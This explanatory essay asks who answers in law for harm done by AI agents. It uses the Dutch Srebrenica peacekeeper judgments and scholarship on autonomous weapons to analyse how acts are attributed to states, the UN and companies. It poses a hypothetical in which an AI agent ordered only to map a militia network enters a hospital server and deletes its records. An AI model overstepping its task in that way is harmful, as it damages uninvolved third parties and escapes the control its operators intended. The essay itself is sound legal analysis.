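# Who answers for harm done by AI agents: attribution to states, companies and operators

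## What attribution is, and who stands behind an AI agent

Attribution is the legal rule that makes an act count as the act of a particular state, organisation or company. Courts need this rule because such bodies can act only through others. A state, for example, arrests people and fires missiles through its officials and soldiers, so a court must decide whose conduct counts as the state's before it can hold the state responsible. AI agents are programs that pursue a task and take actions without a person approving each one. They make that decision harder because several bodies usually contributed to what the program did, and each can blame another.

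International law has the most developed rules on attribution. The International Law Commission, the UN expert body that codifies and develops that law, wrote them down for states in 2001 and for international organisations in 2011. Courts have applied rules of this kind to soldiers whom states lent to UN missions, most famously in the Dutch litigation over the 1995 Srebrenica massacre. A lent soldier answers to both the lending state and the UN. An AI agent that one army owns and another command directs is in a similar position, though how similar is debatable.

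### The chain behind an agent

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, an essay from the non-profit Partnership on AI, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to act without continuous human oversight. Agents book appointments, buy things online, write and run code, and operate other systems through software interfaces. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, gives a more exact definition that a lawyer could use. It defines an agent as goal-oriented, meaning it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. This definition concerns only behaviour, so we can ask who answers for an agent without believing that the software wants anything.

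A chain of organizations stands behind an AI agent. The developer trains the model the agent runs on. A cloud host rents out the computers. The integrator builds the model into a product and decides which tools, passwords and networks the agent can reach. The operator runs the finished agent and sets its task. If the operator is an army unit or a ministry, a state stands behind it. If the state has lent the unit to a UN mission, an international command does too.

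Much of the law depends on who controlled what, and these parties differ considerably in what they can control. An operator chooses the task and when to run the agent but usually cannot retrain the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut a customer off, though it may know nothing about how the customer is using the model. An integrator may have finished its work months before the harm, but the permissions it chose still determine how far a mistake can spread.

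One company can also hold several of these positions at once. However, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that nearly all of them rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the developer and the integrator are normally different companies unless OpenAI, Anthropic or Google made the product itself. The survey also found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries, and only four of the agents had agent-specific safety evaluations. Most of the agents do not disclose to outsiders by default that they are AI. If an agent damages someone's server, the owner may therefore have trouble finding out what caused the damage, let alone which companies made the agent.

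*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) assumes that an agent generally acts for some legal person, meaning a human being or a body that can hold rights and duties, and may deal with other agents that act for someone else. It argues that for every act, the law must be able to establish for whom the agent acted, whether that person had the authority and legal capacity to do the act, and what rights and obligations follow. This includes any authority that one agent has passed on to another. According to the paper, neither technical protocols nor legal processes can supply these answers as fast as agents act. This is a serious problem for commerce between agents, but less so for a damages claim, because the court works months or years later and mainly needs someone to have kept the records.

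### A hospital loses its records

Suppose an army unit of State A runs an AI agent. The army bought the agent from an integrator, which had built it on a developer's model. State A lends the unit to a UN mission, whose commander orders it to map a militia's computer network. During the mapping, the agent enters a hospital's server and deletes records, and the hospital loses €2 million.

State A had kept the power to suspend the agent and discipline the crew. The integrator had set the agent's network permissions too wide. The developer had seen similar intrusions in its own tests and could have cut off access to the model.

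Each party has a defence. State A can reply that a UN commander gave the order. The UN can reply that its commander asked for a map, and that State A's own soldiers ran the agent under State A's control. The integrator can say that it sold a tool and an army chose to connect it to a live network. The developer can say that it had never heard of the hospital. Each defence has some merit, but a court that accepted them all without scrutiny would leave the hospital with nothing.

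*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes a framework for cyber operations that an AI system initiated, with separate findings on which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. A finding on one point does not entail a finding on another. A finding on deployment, for instance, requires a documented authorisation that identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system. In the hospital's case, the system and the deployment both trace to State A, while the command traces to the UN. This is a sensible way to lay out the facts, but it does not settle the legal dispute, because someone still has to decide which finding counts for more. The framework also addresses disputes between states, so it does not cover the integrator or the developer.

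### Attribution and breach

A state is responsible for a wrongful act only when two conditions hold. Under Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), or Articles on State Responsibility, an act or omission must be "attributable to the State under international law" and must constitute "a breach of an international obligation of the State". The International Court of Justice took the conditions in that order in the Tehran hostages case of 1980, considering first how far the acts were legally Iran's and then whether they were compatible with Iran's obligations.

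Attribution and legality are separate questions, though they are easily confused. The International Law Commission writes in its commentary that attributing conduct "says nothing, as such, about the legality or otherwise of that conduct". If State A's agent had mapped the militia's network and stopped there, the mapping would still be an act of State A or of the UN, and it might well be lawful.

If a criminal gang in State A had used the same product to wipe the same server, the hospital's loss would be identical, but the gang's conduct would not be attributed to State A. State A might still be responsible for the inaction of its own authorities, which a court would attribute to it. The Commission gives the example of an embassy seized by private individuals. The host state is not responsible for the seizure as such, but it is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect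 the embassy or regain control of it.

Lawyers call the Articles secondary rules because they determine when a state answers for breaking an obligation. Other rules, called primary rules, create the obligations. Whether deleting a hospital's records breaches one depends on the treaties and general rules that bind State A and the UN, such as those on the sovereignty of the country where the hospital stands. The primary rule also determines what else a claimant must show. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, but many obligations require no intent, and the Commission rejected intent to harm as a general condition. It also rejected damage as a general condition. For example, a state that has promised by treaty to enact a uniform law breaks the promise by not enacting it, even if nobody loses money. So the hospital's €2 million loss matters for what someone owes it, but may not be needed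 to establish that a wrong occurred.

A common worry about AI agents, carried in Just Security, is that their actions are "not directly attributable to a state", and that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms while agents may be unpredictable. Unpredictability bears on breach, not attribution, and whether and how much foreseeability matters varies from one obligation to the next. The software is not an official of State A, but the soldiers who ran it are part of State A's army. Attribution is still difficult because, on the Commission's account, a state acts only when a person or group does something or fails to do it, and nobody in the unit chose to delete anything. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) makes the same observation about automated cyber operations in general, noting that the human conduct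 on which state responsibility traditionally rests becomes hard to see when there is little or no direct human intervention.

Chen and colleagues also warn against confusing different meanings of "attribution". Security specialists use the word for the forensic work of tracing an operation to its source, such as finding traffic from State A's machines in a log file. Governments use it for publicly blaming one another, as when a foreign minister accuses State A on television. Either kind of attribution may be correct without making State A legally responsible, although the log file would be useful evidence.

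### What authority the two sets of articles have

Neither set is a treaty. In resolution 56/83, the General Assembly took note of the 2001 text and commended it to governments. The text's authority comes mostly from custom, which is binding law formed by what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The attribution rules, in Articles 4 to 11, cover state organs, bodies with public powers, organs that one state lends to another, acts beyond authority, private conduct that a state instructs, directs, controls or later adopts, and a few rarer cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that these eight articles reflect custom, citing judgments of the International Court of Justice, states' pleadings and the leading textbooks. A UN compilation found 163 cases that referred to the Articles between 2001 and January 2016. Later compilations, in 2019, 2022 and 2025, identified 86, 83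 and 88 decisions.

Governments are a little more guarded. The United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), a speech to the General Assembly's legal committee, describes the text as a mixture of existing custom and proposals for new law, and notes that states still disagree about the proportions. At the same session, some delegations wanted to negotiate a convention, while others feared that negotiation would upset a careful balance. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, the official summary of that debate, gives 2028 as the date for the next round. The lack of a convention matters little to a court deciding attribution, because the attribution rules have the best claim to be custom.

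The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011), here the Articles on International Organizations, have the same structure as the 2001 articles and the same two conditions, attribution and breach. But the Commission had much less practice to work from, because organisations had seldom taken their disputes to a court or arbitrator, and neither they nor states were often willing to disclose their correspondence. It therefore warned that the provisions "do not necessarily yet have the same authority" as their 2001 counterparts. States still disagreed about the text's status in 2023. According to the United Nations' *Responsibility of international organizations*, a summary of that year's debate, several delegations regarded the text as largely a proposal for developing the law and others as a statement of existing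 custom.

This difference in authority matters in the hospital case. If State A had lent its unit to State B, Article 6 of the 2001 text would apply. But State A lent the unit to the UN, and the Commission left officials who act as organs of an organisation outside the 2001 text. The central question, whether the conduct is attributable to State A, the UN or both, therefore falls under the less authoritative set of articles. The Commission expressly allowed that the same conduct may be attributable to a state and an organisation at once, which lawyers call dual attribution.

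In the 2011 text, "agent" means an official, or another person or entity, whom an organisation has charged with carrying out one of its functions. An AI product may be called an agent without meeting this definition.

### Companies and individual people

Neither set of articles binds a company. A company's conduct can be attributed to a state, for instance when a contractor acts on an army's instructions, but then the state answers for it under international law. Otherwise, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call on companies to prevent and mitigate harm to human rights, but, as Just Security notes, nobody can enforce them internationally. If the hospital wants money from the integrator or the developer, it has to sue under national law. Even a claim against the UN might be brought that way, since the International Law Commission expected that a private claimant in a national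 court would probably rely on national law, which its articles do not cover.

Criminal guilt is a separate matter, which both texts leave aside, the 2001 one in Article 58 and the 2011 one in Article 66. A state does not escape responsibility by putting its officer on trial, and acting for the state does not excuse the officer. The tests also differ. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, imagines a general who deploys an autonomous weapon in a city although it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The weapon destroys a school. To convict the general, a court must find the state of mind the crime requires, which may be intent or something less, such as the conscious acceptance of a risk. The state might be responsible for the same strike without any such finding.

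Coco treats the AI system as a tool that cannot have a guilty mind, and describes how hard it is to single out one culprit among the programmers, companies, commanders and politicians who all contributed. State responsibility reduces this problem. International law treats the state as a single unit, so the hospital need not discover which of State A's soldiers or departments was most to blame, and State A cannot avoid responsibility by giving its cyber command a separate legal personality. But the hospital must still identify the actors, and their connection with the state, with reasonable certainty.

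### The questions in order

A court working through the hospital's case from the beginning would have eight questions to consider. Taking them in order saves effort, because there is little point in arguing about who controlled an act before identifying the act.

1. What was the act? It could be the deletion, the entry into the server, the commander's order, or the decision to connect the agent to a live network in the first place.
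2. Whose body did it? The unit belongs to State A's army. A private contractor in the same chair would need a different rule.
3. Was that body on loan? State A had lent the unit to the UN, but it had not let go of it entirely.
4. Who controlled the act? The UN commander ordered the mapping, and State A could have suspended the agent.
5. Did the act go beyond orders? The order covered a militia's network, and the agent deleted a hospital's files.
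6. Do the companies answer? The wide permissions were the integrator's work, and the model was the developer's.
7. Did anyone fail to prevent it? The developer had seen such intrusions in its tests, and State A had the means to stop the agent.
8. Who pays, and how much of the €2 million?

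## How the Dutch courts decided who answered for Srebrenica

Between 2008 and 2019, Dutch courts worked through most of these questions in two lines of cases about a real unit on loan, a Dutch battalion that served with the UN in Bosnia. In the first, Hasan Nuhanović and the family of Rizo Mustafić sued over the deaths of relatives whom the battalion had sent away from its base. In the second, the Mothers of Srebrenica, a foundation representing about 6,000 bereaved relatives, sued over almost everything the battalion did as the enclave fell. The foundation also sued the UN, but the UN had immunity, so the judgments discussed here concern only the Netherlands. The Netherlands lost the first line of cases and won most of the second.

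### July 1995

In April 1993 the UN Security Council demanded that the warring parties treat Srebrenica, a besieged Muslim enclave in eastern Bosnia, as a safe area. The UN force commander estimated that deterring attacks on such areas would take roughly 34,000 more troops. The Council settled for a "light option" of about 7,600, backed by the threat of air attack. The Netherlands offered a battalion, known as Dutchbat, whose first troops arrived in March 1994. They set up headquarters in an abandoned factory at Potočari, about five kilometres from the city. Most of the litigation concerned what happened in and around this compound.

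According to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019), UN commanders gave the battalion its operational orders. The Netherlands could withdraw the troops or end its participation, and it remained in charge of discipline, personnel matters, supplies and preparing the troops. In the hospital's case, State A has a similar arrangement with the UN.

The Bosnian Serb army, under General Ratko Mladić, attacked on 6 July 1995. Dutchbat abandoned observation posts as the attackers closed in and repeatedly asked for air support. Planes dropped bombs once, on the afternoon of 11 July, and the city fell less than two hours later. At least 20,000 refugees headed for Potočari. About 5,000 of them sheltered in the compound's vehicle halls, and the rest stayed next to the compound in an area Dutchbat had marked off with tape and armoured vehicles. Another 10,000 to 15,000 men fled into the woods.

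At 18:45 that evening General Gobilliard, the deputy UN commander in Sarajevo, ordered Dutchbat to take "all reasonable measures to protect refugees and civilians in your care". Later, two of the highest-ranking Dutch officers met General Janvier, the UN force commander, in Zagreb, and together they decided to evacuate the refugees and the battalion. A Dutch court later put this decision at 23:00. Meanwhile Dutchbat's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Karremans, was negotiating with Mladić, who said his forces would screen the men for war criminals and eventually said he would provide the transport himself.

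The Bosnian Serb buses arrived on 12 July. The refugees rushed them and were in danger of trampling one another, so Dutchbat formed a corridor of vehicles, tape and soldiers, and let people through in groups. The courts call this the "sluice". Bosnian Serb soldiers pulled men out of the line as it moved. Over the two days of the evacuation, Dutch soldiers found bodies, heard single shots at intervals through the night, and saw a pile of identity papers outside a house where the Bosnian Serbs were holding the men.

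When the evacuation resumed on 13 July, the refugees outside the compound went first. Those inside, including about 350 men and boys, followed from the late afternoon. Major Franken, the deputy commander, had ordered a list of the men's names and faxed it to Dutch and international authorities, hoping this would protect the men. Over the next few days Bosnian Serb forces killed about 7,000 men from the enclave in mass executions.

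### Six judgments

The courts drew on rules from both sets of articles. Under the 2001 text, a state answers for its own organs (Article 4) and for people who in fact act on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8). Under the 2011 text, an organisation answers for its own organs (Article 6) and for an organ that a state has lent it, if the organisation has effective control over the conduct (Article 7). Effective control means actual control over the specific act or operation in which the wrong occurred. Article 8 of the 2011 text is a different rule from Article 8 of the 2001 text and deals with acts beyond an organ's authority.

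Ryngaert and Spijkers (2019), in *The End of the Road*, a commentary on the litigation, traced which articles each court used:

| Judgment | Conduct at issue | Articles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| District Court, 2008 (Nuhanović and Mustafić) | Sending relatives away from the compound | 2001 text only | The UN's conduct alone; claims dismissed |
| Court of Appeal, 2011 | The same | Mainly Article 7 (2011 text) | Netherlands liable for three deaths |
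| Supreme Court, 2013 | The same | Article 7 (2011 text) with Article 8 (2001 text) | Upheld |
| District Court, 2014 (Mothers of Srebrenica) | Dutchbat's conduct before and after the city fell | Article 7 (2011 text) | Liable for helping to deport the men in the compound |
| Court of Appeal, 2017 | The same | Articles 7 and 8 (2011 text) | Sluice and compound both wrongful; 30% of damage for the compound only |
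| Supreme Court, 2019 | The same | Almost entirely Article 8 (2001 text) | Only the compound wrongful; 10% of damage |

### Nuhanović and Mustafić

Hasan Nuhanović interpreted for UN military observers at the compound and was on a list of local staff who could leave with Dutchbat. His parents and younger brother Muhamed were not on it. Franken refused to add Muhamed, who had no UN pass. At about 19:30 on 13 July, after the other refugees had gone, Hasan's parents and brother had to leave. Franken told the father, Ibro, that he could stay because he had taken part in the talks with Mladić. Ibro chose to go with his wife and son, and Bosnian Serb forces killed all three.

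Rizo Mustafić was an electrician at the compound. According to Ryngaert and Spijkers, he was on the list, but because of an administrative mix-up the soldiers did not know this and told him to leave. Vlas (2013), the Advocate General who advised the Supreme Court, recorded his family's complaint that Dutchbat sent him away on 13 July and did not take him with it when it left on 21 July.

The District Court dismissed both claims in 2008. According to the Hague Court of Appeal's (2011) summary, the District Court reasoned that the Netherlands had transferred operational command and control to the UN, so the battalion's conduct was the UN's alone. It would have made an exception if the Dutch government had overridden the UN's command, for example by telling the troops to ignore UN orders, but Dutch instructions that ran parallel to the UN's were not enough. The court saw good arguments that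 Dutchbat had disobeyed Gobilliard's order to protect civilians by standing by while the Bosnian Serbs took the men away. This did not help Nuhanović, because any such failure would have been the UN's.

In 2011 the Court of Appeal reversed the result by asking who had effective control over the conduct in dispute, rather than who held command and control over the battalion in general. The court accepted that two bodies could have such control at once, so it examined only the Netherlands and left the UN's position open.

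The evidence of Dutch control was fairly strong. The court did not believe that two of the country's highest-ranking officers had travelled to Zagreb merely to hear what Janvier would decide. Voorhoeve, the Dutch defence minister, had given instructions that Dutchbat must not cooperate in any separate treatment of the men, and had told Karremans to "save as much as possible". General Nicolai, a Dutch officer who was chief of staff at the UN headquarters in Sarajevo, had sent Karremans instructions as negotiator for both the UN and the Dutch government. Nicolai testified that when the government says something like that, "as a military officer you just carry it out". Karremans wrote to Mladić that he had received a message from the authorities of the Netherlands. The court concluded that the government was giving orders, not just passing on its concerns. It added that the Netherlands could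 have prevented the conduct if it had known about it. The Supreme Court rejected this last argument eight years later.

On breach, the court applied the law of Bosnia and Herzegovina together with the right to life and the ban on inhuman treatment. It examined each member of the family separately:

- Muhamed: Dutchbat wronged him. By 19:30 the women and children had gone, so keeping him put none of them at risk. There was enough food and water for one more person, and no sign that the Bosnian Serbs had forced Dutchbat to send him out.
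- Ibro: Dutchbat did not wrong him, since he had permission to stay. The Netherlands was still liable for his death, because anyone could have predicted that a father would go with his minor son.
- Nasiha, the mother: the claim failed. Nuhanović had argued that as a woman she had nothing to fear from the Serbs, and the court therefore saw no reason why Dutchbat should have kept her from leaving.

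The Supreme Court upheld the rulings in both cases in 2013. It defined effective control as "factual control over specific conduct" and approved of leaving open whether the UN had such control, according to Opinio Juris' *Supreme Court Decision Rendered in Dutchbat Case*. The Netherlands had also asked the courts to show restraint in reviewing military decisions. The Supreme Court replied that such restraint would leave courts almost no scope to assess what troops do on a peace mission, though judges must allow for the pressure of war, according to its press release, *State responsible for death of three Muslim men in Srebrenica* (2013). No government had previously been held to account for the conduct of its peacekeepers under a UN mandate, according to the International Crimes Database's *The State of the Netherlands v. Hasan Nuhanović*.

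### The Mothers of Srebrenica and the line at 23:00

The foundation brought a far wider claim. It argued that Dutchbat had done too little to stop the Bosnian Serb advance and protect the population, and had helped too much with the evacuation. In 2014 the District Court dismissed most of the claim but held the Netherlands liable for cooperating in the deportation of the men whom the Bosnian Serbs took from the compound on the afternoon of 13 July and then killed.

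Both sides appealed, and in 2017 the Court of Appeal set out the timeline that the Supreme Court later adopted. Because the Netherlands had handed command and control to the UN, the UN had effective control in principle. The claimants had to prove that the Netherlands had also controlled a specific act, and they could not do so for any act before 23:00 on 11 July. The court held that a transition period began at that hour, during which the Netherlands had effective control over Dutchbat's humanitarian aid and its part in the evacuation, because the Dutch government had taken part in the decision at the highest level.

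The foundation contested the first half of this before the Supreme Court and lost. The conduct before 23:00 included:

- abandoning the observation posts and surrendering weapons
- holding fire as the Bosnian Serbs advanced
- whatever advice soldiers gave to men who fled into the woods
- letting some 5,000 people into the compound
- requesting air support, or failing to

The claimants pointed to Voorhoeve, who had said on television on 10 July that commanders were to avoid casualties above all and that he wanted everyone home safely. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands held that the state must have had effective control over the particular act, and that such a general instruction does not give it that control over everything its troops later do. It was also not enough that the Netherlands kept disciplinary powers and criminal jurisdiction over the soldiers (its organic command), or that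 some of the conduct may have violated UN orders. The Netherlands therefore did not answer for Dutchbat's failure to prevent the fall of the city.

At 23:00 Dutchbat was still part of the UN force and the Netherlands had not formally taken back command, but Dutch officials had begun to decide what the battalion would do next. In the hospital's case, a court following this approach would look for a point at which State A's own officials began to decide how the mapping should go. So far there is no such point, since the UN commander gave the order and State A only kept the power to suspend the agent.

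The judgment of the Supreme Court of the Netherlands draws the line at 23:00 on 11 July. But the court's press summary, *Dutch State bears very limited liability in 'Mothers of Srebrenica' case* (2019), at one point puts the line at the start of the evacuation on 12 July.

The Supreme Court's 2019 judgment contains almost no reasoning on Dutch control after 23:00. Ryngaert and Spijkers point out that nobody challenged the Court of Appeal's finding of control. The Netherlands appealed on whether Dutchbat had acted wrongfully and on the damages, so the Supreme Court restated that the Netherlands had effective control from then on. This limits how much a later claimant can draw from the judgment. The Court of Appeal had inferred control over the whole evacuation from a joint decision to carry it out. The Supreme Court never had to decide whether such a decision amounts to control over a specific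 act, such as letting 350 men walk out of a vehicle hall, under the strict test it applied to the earlier acts. The more detailed evidence of Dutch orders is in the 2011 judgment, and that case concerned only the people who sued in it.

### The buses and the compound

With attribution settled, the Supreme Court still had to decide whether Dutchbat's conduct on 13 July was wrongful. In this case, unlike Nuhanović's, the parties accepted that Dutch law applied. The court read the general duty of care in the Dutch Civil Code in light of the rights to life and physical integrity in the European Convention on Human Rights. It first asked whether the command knew, or ought to have known, of a real risk that the Bosnian Serbs would violate those rights. If so, it then asked whether Dutchbat failed to take measures one could reasonably expect of it in a war, under pressure and with few resources.

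The courts found that Dutchbat's command knew of the risk from the evening of 12 July. Franken gave evidence that he was unsure whether the Bosnian Serbs would execute all the men, but this made no difference because a real risk was enough. The outcome therefore depended on what Dutchbat could have done.

The Hague Court of Appeal had held that Dutch soldiers acted wrongfully outside the compound by forming a "sluice" that led people to the buses in groups, because this made it easier for the Bosnian Serbs to pick out the men. According to *The Netherlands partially liable for losses of Mothers of Srebrenica*, the court's summary of its 2017 ruling, it accepted that the evacuation could continue and that it saved thousands of women and children. The fact that the Bosnian Serbs would have taken the men anyway did not, in the court's view, excuse the sluice, but it meant that the relatives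 received no compensation for it.

The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that the Bosnian Serbs would have carried on without Dutchbat, and that Dutchbat knew this. Stopping would not have helped the men, while the women, children and elderly would have faced a crush at the buses and rougher treatment from Mladić's soldiers. The court therefore held that continuing to help was not wrongful.

Ryngaert and Spijkers quote the legal scholar Tom Dannenbaum, who wrote that the ruling "whitewashes the participation of UN peacekeepers in genocidal sorting". They find the ruling understandable, since it is unclear what else Dutchbat could have done with the information and resources it had. That seems right under negligence law, if one accepts the finding that stopping would have changed nothing for the men. But Dannenbaum objects that taking part in the sorting was wrong whether or not it made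 a difference, and a test based on reasonable measures to avoid a risk leaves little room for that objection.

Both courts found that Dutchbat wronged the roughly 350 men inside the compound, who were out of sight in a vehicle hall. Dutchbat could have told them what was happening to men outside and offered them the choice of staying while their families left, but it let them walk out with everyone else. The Netherlands argued that keeping the men back would have required force, but the courts found that men who knew the danger would have stayed willingly. The Netherlands also argued that food, water and medicine were running out. There was certainly too little for 5,000 people, but the Netherlands had not shown that there was too little to keep 350 for some time longer. Dutchbat could still have reconsidered letting the men stay if the Bosnian Serbs discovered them.

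The courts found nothing to indicate that the Bosnian Serbs knew about the men in the hall. This is hard to reconcile with another fact established in the judgment, that Franken told the Bosnian Serbs about his list of 251 names. Vlas, advising the Supreme Court again in 2019, thought that Dutchbat had not acted wrongfully inside the compound either, because the men would have been at very high risk even if they had stayed. The court replied, in effect, that a small chance of survival was still worth offering.

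### What the 10% measures

The Supreme Court held the Netherlands liable for 10% of the damage suffered by the relatives of the men in the compound. This is the best-known figure from the litigation and the one people most often misread. It does not mean that the Netherlands was 10% responsible for Srebrenica and that the UN, alone or together with the Bosnian Serbs, was responsible for the other 90%. In *The State of the Netherlands v. Respondents & Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica*, Boon (2020) writes that the Court of Appeal "assigned 30 percent liability to the Netherlands". Boon then explains the number, but a hurried reader could easily take it for a share of the responsibility.

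The 10% is the Supreme Court's estimate of the chance that the men would have escaped the Bosnian Serbs if Dutchbat had let them choose to stay. The Court of Appeal had put that chance at 30%. Neither court compared the Netherlands' fault with anyone else's or found that the UN owed the rest of the damages.

The earlier cases confirm this. In Nuhanović the UN's role was just as large, and the Court of Appeal did not decide whether the UN had control, but the Netherlands was liable for the deaths of Muhamed and Ibro without a percentage reduction. This was because Muhamed would very probably have lived had he stayed in the compound. Those still alive and well there on the evening of 13 July reached safety with Dutchbat. According to Ryngaert and Spijkers, the Netherlands first offered €20,000 per relative in the Nuhanović and Mustafić cases as full compensation, and the relatives later accepted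 a higher, undisclosed sum.

In the foundation's case, the courts divided responsibility by time and conduct. The Netherlands was not liable for anything before 23:00 on 11 July, because the conduct was not attributable to it, or for the sluice, because that conduct was attributable but lawful. It was liable for the compound, and the percentage applied to that liability. The 2019 judgment still did not order it to pay anyone, because the foundation could not claim money under Dutch law and none of the individual claimants was a relative of a man from the compound. The relatives who qualified had to come forward separately, and the Netherlands accepted its liability to them on the day of the judgment.

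### Inconsistent use of the articles

The two lines of cases reached reasonably consistent results, but their reasoning is less consistent. Ryngaert and Spijkers argue that a court could sensibly have started from either of two positions. If Dutchbat became an organ of the UN, the UN answers for it, unless the Netherlands exceptionally had effective control over a specific act. If Dutchbat remained an organ of the Netherlands, the Netherlands answers, unless the UN had effective control. The starting position determines who answers when there is little evidence of control.

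Ryngaert and Spijkers read the Supreme Court's Nuhanović judgment as treating Dutchbat as neither the UN's organ nor the Netherlands'. In their view, the court combined Article 7 of the 2011 text with Article 8 of the 2001 text, which made Dutchbat "basically no one's organ" and made attribution depend entirely on control. In 2017 the Court of Appeal said that Dutchbat was an organ of the UN and derived this from Article 7. Ryngaert and Spijkers find that hard to follow, because Article 7 is about an organ that a state has lent and, read literally, implies that the troops remain the state's. By 2019 the Supreme Court was treating Dutchbat as the UN's organ and hardly mentioned Article 7.

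The court explained the change by pointing to Nuhanović, where it had held that lending troops to the UN does not make their conduct exclusively the UN's. Nobody reopened that question in 2019, so the court saw no direct need for the rules on organisations. Ryngaert and Spijkers are unconvinced, because the UN was not a party to either case and the court was in the same position both times. The court's choice can be partly defended, because the parties agreed in 2019 that Dutchbat was a UN organ and the court took this as its starting point. But that agreement also makes the judgment a poor authority on whether lent troops become a UN organ when someone disputes it. Boon concludes more broadly from the court's preference for the 2001 text that the 2011 articles have not become established.

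Ryngaert and Spijkers also doubt that the litigation will make states answer for their peacekeepers much more often. The Netherlands had effective control only because the mission had collapsed and the Dutch government had helped decide what to do next. On an ordinary mission, where the UN gives the orders and the state that sent the troops stays out of operations, they expect the conduct to be attributed to the UN. Boon expects the same and regrets it, because victims who cannot sue the UN would then have no one to sue.

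## Finding an act the law can attribute when software acted

The Dutch courts did not have to decide whether anyone had acted, because Franken had refused to add Muhamed to the list and soldiers had formed the sluice. The dispute was about whose soldiers they were. In the hospital's case, the agent generated and ran the command that deleted the records, and no soldier typed or approved it. The International Law Commission's commentary on the Articles on State Responsibility requires "some action or omission by a human being or group" for every act of a state. On a literal reading, the deletion is not conduct. The hospital therefore needs to identify a human act it can rely on instead, or give a reason to treat the deletion as if a person had carried it out.

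### Whether a human act must cause the breach

Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, looks for a human act and sets a fairly demanding test for it. Her argument has four premises:

1. State responsibility depends on human conduct. Companies and other collective bodies count because people make them up.
2. The human conduct must have caused the breach or contributed to it.
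3. An operator who supervises a system on paper may contribute nothing. AI systems work at a speed and scale that people cannot follow, and operators tend to accept what the system recommends, a habit known as automation bias.
4. Other people made choices earlier that did contribute, when they designed the system, bought it or planned the operation. An example is the decision to deploy a system without checking that it is reliable.

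The search for an attributable act therefore moves from the operator to commanders, buyers and developers. A state may also breach separate duties when it develops or buys a system. Boutin works through four scenarios that differ in how much the operator can influence. She concludes that states face no "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which nobody answers.

In one case, a soldier uses object-recognition software as a visual aid while also looking at the object directly. The soldier's acts contribute to the outcome, and the law attributes them to the state because soldiers are state organs.

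A second scenario involves systems that run by themselves once switched on, such as air defences that identify and fire at incoming threats. The operator may be able to abort an attack, but has little time and little idea of what is happening, so Boutin disregards this power. The relevant human conduct is the decision to deploy the system and to set the limits within which it may fire.

The third is a grey area, where software recommends targets and an operator decides whether to attack. If the operator can really assess the recommendations, the operator's conduct is enough for attribution. If the software works too fast for that, Boutin would look to the officers who chose to adopt and deploy it, because they could have inquired into its risks and decided how closely people should supervise it.

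Finally, Boutin imagines future systems that evolve beyond human control. The link to any human conduct might then be too weak, but she says a court could still attribute the system's acts to the state under Article 8, by treating the system itself as acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. She is uneasy about this because it implies that software is an independent agent and supports giving it legal personality. Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) reports that Boutin absolves the state in this scenario, which overlooks the Article 8 route.

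The second premise is the most open to attack, and Gaeta (2024) rejects it in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*. Roberto Ago, whose reports to the Commission shaped the attribution rules, wrote that attribution has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". The Commission's commentary likewise bases attribution on legal criteria, "not on the mere recognition of a link of factual causality". Gaeta argues that attribution depends on people having acted to perform a function of the state, so if soldiers deployed the system, everything it did in the attack is part of the state's act, including what nobody intended or could predict.

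Gaeta also finds an inconsistency in the four scenarios. Boutin accepts the decision to use an air defence system as a sufficient cause of what the system does. The same reasoning should apply to the most autonomous system imaginable, because someone also decides to use it. If any decision to deploy a system counts as a cause, the causal requirement does not exclude any case.

Gaeta has the better reading of the Commission's text, and Boutin presents the causal link only as arguable. Both agree that a state acts through people, but they differ over how far from the operator a court must look to find those people. Gaeta also worries that states, which already disclose little about their military operations, could use the causal test to deny that an attack was their act by claiming that their software had behaved in a way no one could explain.

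Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reaches a similar conclusion by slightly different reasoning. She imagines an army base with an automated defence system that identifies armed people approaching. Villagers carrying machetes for protection flee an attack at night and head towards the base. In one version, human sentries confirm that the group looks hostile and the commander authorises fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without human approval.

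Pacholska argues that the wrongful act in the second version is the commander's decision to use such a system. The commander is an organ of the state, so the decision is attributable to the state without proof of a causal link. In the first version there may be no violation, because she thinks an honest and reasonable mistake about a target does not break the rule against attacking civilians. The result would be the same if a sentry alone had made the mistake, so AI does not create that gap. Gaeta disagrees and holds that, for many of the rules on attacks, such a mistake does not excuse a breach.

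The choice between these two replies to Boutin matters in practice. Pacholska attributes a decision, and a careful decision may be lawful even if the result is terrible, whereas Gaeta attributes the whole operation, including its results. If State A had tested its agent thoroughly before connecting it to a live network, it would much prefer a court to follow Pacholska.

### Treating the software as an agent of the state

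Pacholska has some reservations about her own answer. If the state's responsibility depends on a commander's wrongful conduct, the commander may face disciplinary or even criminal charges, which seems unfair to her when a complex system passed its legal review and then malfunctioned in conditions like those of its tests. The worry is somewhat overstated, because a state can be responsible without anyone being convicted. Still, it leads her to ask whether a state could simply be responsible for what its weapons do.

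No general rule of international law makes a state answer for its objects, though special regimes exist, such as the one for damage caused by space objects. Pacholska therefore suggests reading Article 4, the rule on organs, as if it covered "organs or agents", a phrase the Commission often uses in its commentary. A fully autonomous weapon would then count as a state agent, and its conduct would be attributed to the state by analogy with the conduct of an organ. She defines "fully autonomous" weapons as machine-learning systems that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework.

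Pacholska presents this as a proposal for what the law ought to become ("entirely de lege ferenda") and notes that nobody has ever used this route in practice. She limits it to state responsibility, so the software would gain neither legal personality nor moral standing.

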